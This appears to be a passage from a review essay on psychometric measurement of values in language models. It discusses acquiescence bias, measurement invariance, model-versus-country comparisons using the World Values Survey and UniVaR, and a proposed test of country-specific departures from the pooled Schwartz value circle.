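Reversed items can reveal a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Someone who agrees that she keeps her things tidy should disagree that she leaves them lying around. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that people's scores on normal and reversed items correlate negatively, as they should (−0.69 to −0.82), while models' scores correlate positively (+0.61 to +0.81). The PVQ has no reversed items, so it cannot reveal this behaviour. Centring removes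 a tendency that affects all items equally, but not a tendency to approve of whatever sounds virtuous.

Researchers could avoid role-playing by treating different models as the respondents. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports answers from 50 models to 45 questionnaires and finds that the models differ mainly along one dimension, while a circle needs two. If that dimension is largely a habit of answering high or low, as Meyer and colleagues' results suggest it could be, researchers would have to remove it before testing whether the differences between models follow the value circle.

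### When the same answer means something different

Comparing a model's answers with people's also assumes that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without it, researchers cannot interpret a model's test scores as they would a person's. The usual way to test it starts from a simple equation for each item:

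rating = τ + λ × strength of the value + error.

Here τ is the average rating given by people with a value strength of zero, and λ is how much the rating rises with each unit of value strength. The lowest level of invariance, configural invariance, requires the same items to belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires each item's λ to be the same in both groups, and scalar invariance further requires each item's τ to be the same.

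Suppose two groups care equally about tradition, with a strength of 3, and λ is 0.8 in both. If τ is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, perhaps because a translation makes the item sound more attractive, their average ratings will be 3.4 and 4.4. A researcher who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that the second group is more traditional. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore calls for scalar invariance, or a similar condition for ordered response options, before anyone compares average scores.

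Comparing circles requires less, because adding a constant to an item or stretching its scale does not change how it correlates with other items. The different values of τ in the example would therefore not affect the map. The items for each value must still measure that value in both groups, which is roughly what configural invariance requires. Survey answers can therefore support the claim that a model's values are arranged like people's even when they cannot support the claim that it cares more about tradition than Norwegians do.

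*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes research in which three models answered a standard personality questionnaire. Their answers did not have the expected five-factor structure, although the scales looked internally consistent. The models also tended to agree with opposite statements, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Internal consistency therefore does not guarantee that a scale measures the intended trait in a model.

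Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance, because human surveys often fail to meet it too. *GYROval* uses political scientist Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which concern freedom and equality. Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while Sokolov found that only one part of the index, on matters such as abortion and divorce, was equivalent across countries. Other researchers reply that ignoring failures of invariance distorts the conclusions. A mismatch between a model's answers and a country's could therefore come from the model, the translation, or a survey that does not work equally well in every country.

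### Models compared with countries

The largest comparison with national surveys so far collected many answers per model, which avoids some of these problems but not the others. For *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, family and work. To put both on one scale, they converted the survey's questions into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

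Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average scores rather than in the spread of answers. Of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues list in detail, 11 also gave less varied answers than the least varied country. The researchers conclude that models share a narrow and idealised set of values.

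This conclusion concerns average priorities, so it requires scalar invariance, and the scores seem to depend heavily on the survey. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored highest on stimulation, whereas in Rozen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 scored below its own average on stimulation with both the value-anchor and the name prompts. The two studies used different models, but they also used different surveys. Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the PVQ to measure the values in his theory, whereas the World Values Survey has other purposes, and language models assigned its questions to values. Zhang and colleagues also don't test how the values correlate within each country, so their results neither support nor contradict a circle of values in the models.

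In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers across languages instead of nationalities. They generated thousands of questions about 87 values, such as whether to work overtime or protect one's free time, and collected about a million answers from models in up to 25 languages. After translating everything into English, they trained an embedding model called UniVaR to recognise when two sets of answers came from the same model in the same language. They then tested UniVaR on answers to new questions from 15 models, seven of which had not contributed to the training.

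A simple method that looks for the most similar known answers picked the right combination of model and language, out of 127, 20.4% of the time using UniVaR. It was right 4.0% of the time with the best ordinary embedding model, and guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. UniVaR's accuracy fell below 3% on questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, so it does not simply recognise each model's style. Its advantage was smaller with a trained linear classifier, which reached 18.7% with UniVaR and 11.8% with the best ordinary embeddings.

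On a map of these embeddings, answers from different models in the same language mostly cluster together, even though the training treated them as different cases. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close to one another, as are German, French and Spanish. Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that this resembles the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. In one of their examples, ChatGPT stressed individual liberty when asked about vaccination in English and social responsibility when asked in Chinese.

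The resemblance between the two maps is only visual, since the UniVaR paper reports no score for how well they match. Answers about values may also mention local laws, religions or institutions, which would help to identify the language without reflecting different priorities. More importantly, UniVaR can't show how values are arranged around the value circle in each language, because it combines everything that distinguishes the answers into one embedding and doesn't score benevolence, power and the other values separately.

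Other multilingual studies have the same limitation for this purpose. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) covers psychological scales in eight languages. It uses a light role-playing prompt to stop models from refusing to answer, but the prompt makes it harder to tell a model's own answers from a character's. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from stories in different languages. Language models labelled these morals for Schwartz's ten values and assigned the values more often to the models' morals than to people's, which is a difference in how often the values appear rather than in how they relate to each other.

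### A test that the pooled circle cannot pass

Rozen and colleagues compared all their maps with the pooled map from 49 cultural groups. This is a weak test of whether a model has information about particular societies, because most societies share roughly the same circle of values. If, for example, the pooled correlations account for 90% of the variation in one country's correlations, a model that gave the pooled pattern for every country would match that country's pattern with a correlation of about 0.95 (√0.9), even if it had no information specific to that country.

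Researchers could instead test whether a model reproduces each country's departures from the pooled circle. If hedonism and stimulation correlate at 0.3 in the pooled data but at 0.6 in Brazil, Brazil's departure for that pair is +0.3. Researchers would calculate the departures for all 171 pairs of values in each country, do the same with the model's answers for that country, and correlate the two sets. A model that repeats the pooled circle for every country would have departures of zero, so it would get no credit.

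None of these studies has run such a test, although the public 49-group dataset would allow it. The dataset averages about 1,100 people per group, so chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.03, and departures of 0.1 or more should be measurable. Splitting each country's respondents in half and comparing the two halves' departures would show how well even a perfect model could do.

The hard part is simulating a population for each country. Telling a model which country to represent may not be enough. When Khan and colleagues tried this with 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Automatically optimised prompts reduced this to 1.9 times, so a person from a different country was still a better guide than the model. Value anchors would create another problem, because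 spreading them evenly pushes every country's map towards the same circle. Random combinations of age, occupation and religion, in the proportions found in each country's sample, would leave more room for differences between countries.

Two controls would help to interpret a success. The first is to shuffle the names of the countries, since a model that adds similar errors everywhere might match some departures by luck. The second is to run an embedding model on each translation of the questionnaire to measure how similar the items are. If the Portuguese items for hedonism and stimulation are worded more alike than the English ones, both people's answers and a model's could reflect the translation instead of the culture.

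Researchers could run a similar test on activations by extracting value directions from texts written in each language and checking whether their arrangement departs from the pooled circle as the survey answers do. The English-derived directions in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also steered answers in four other languages. If that is because models use much the same value directions in every language, they may reproduce the circle that countries share but miss most of the differences between countries.
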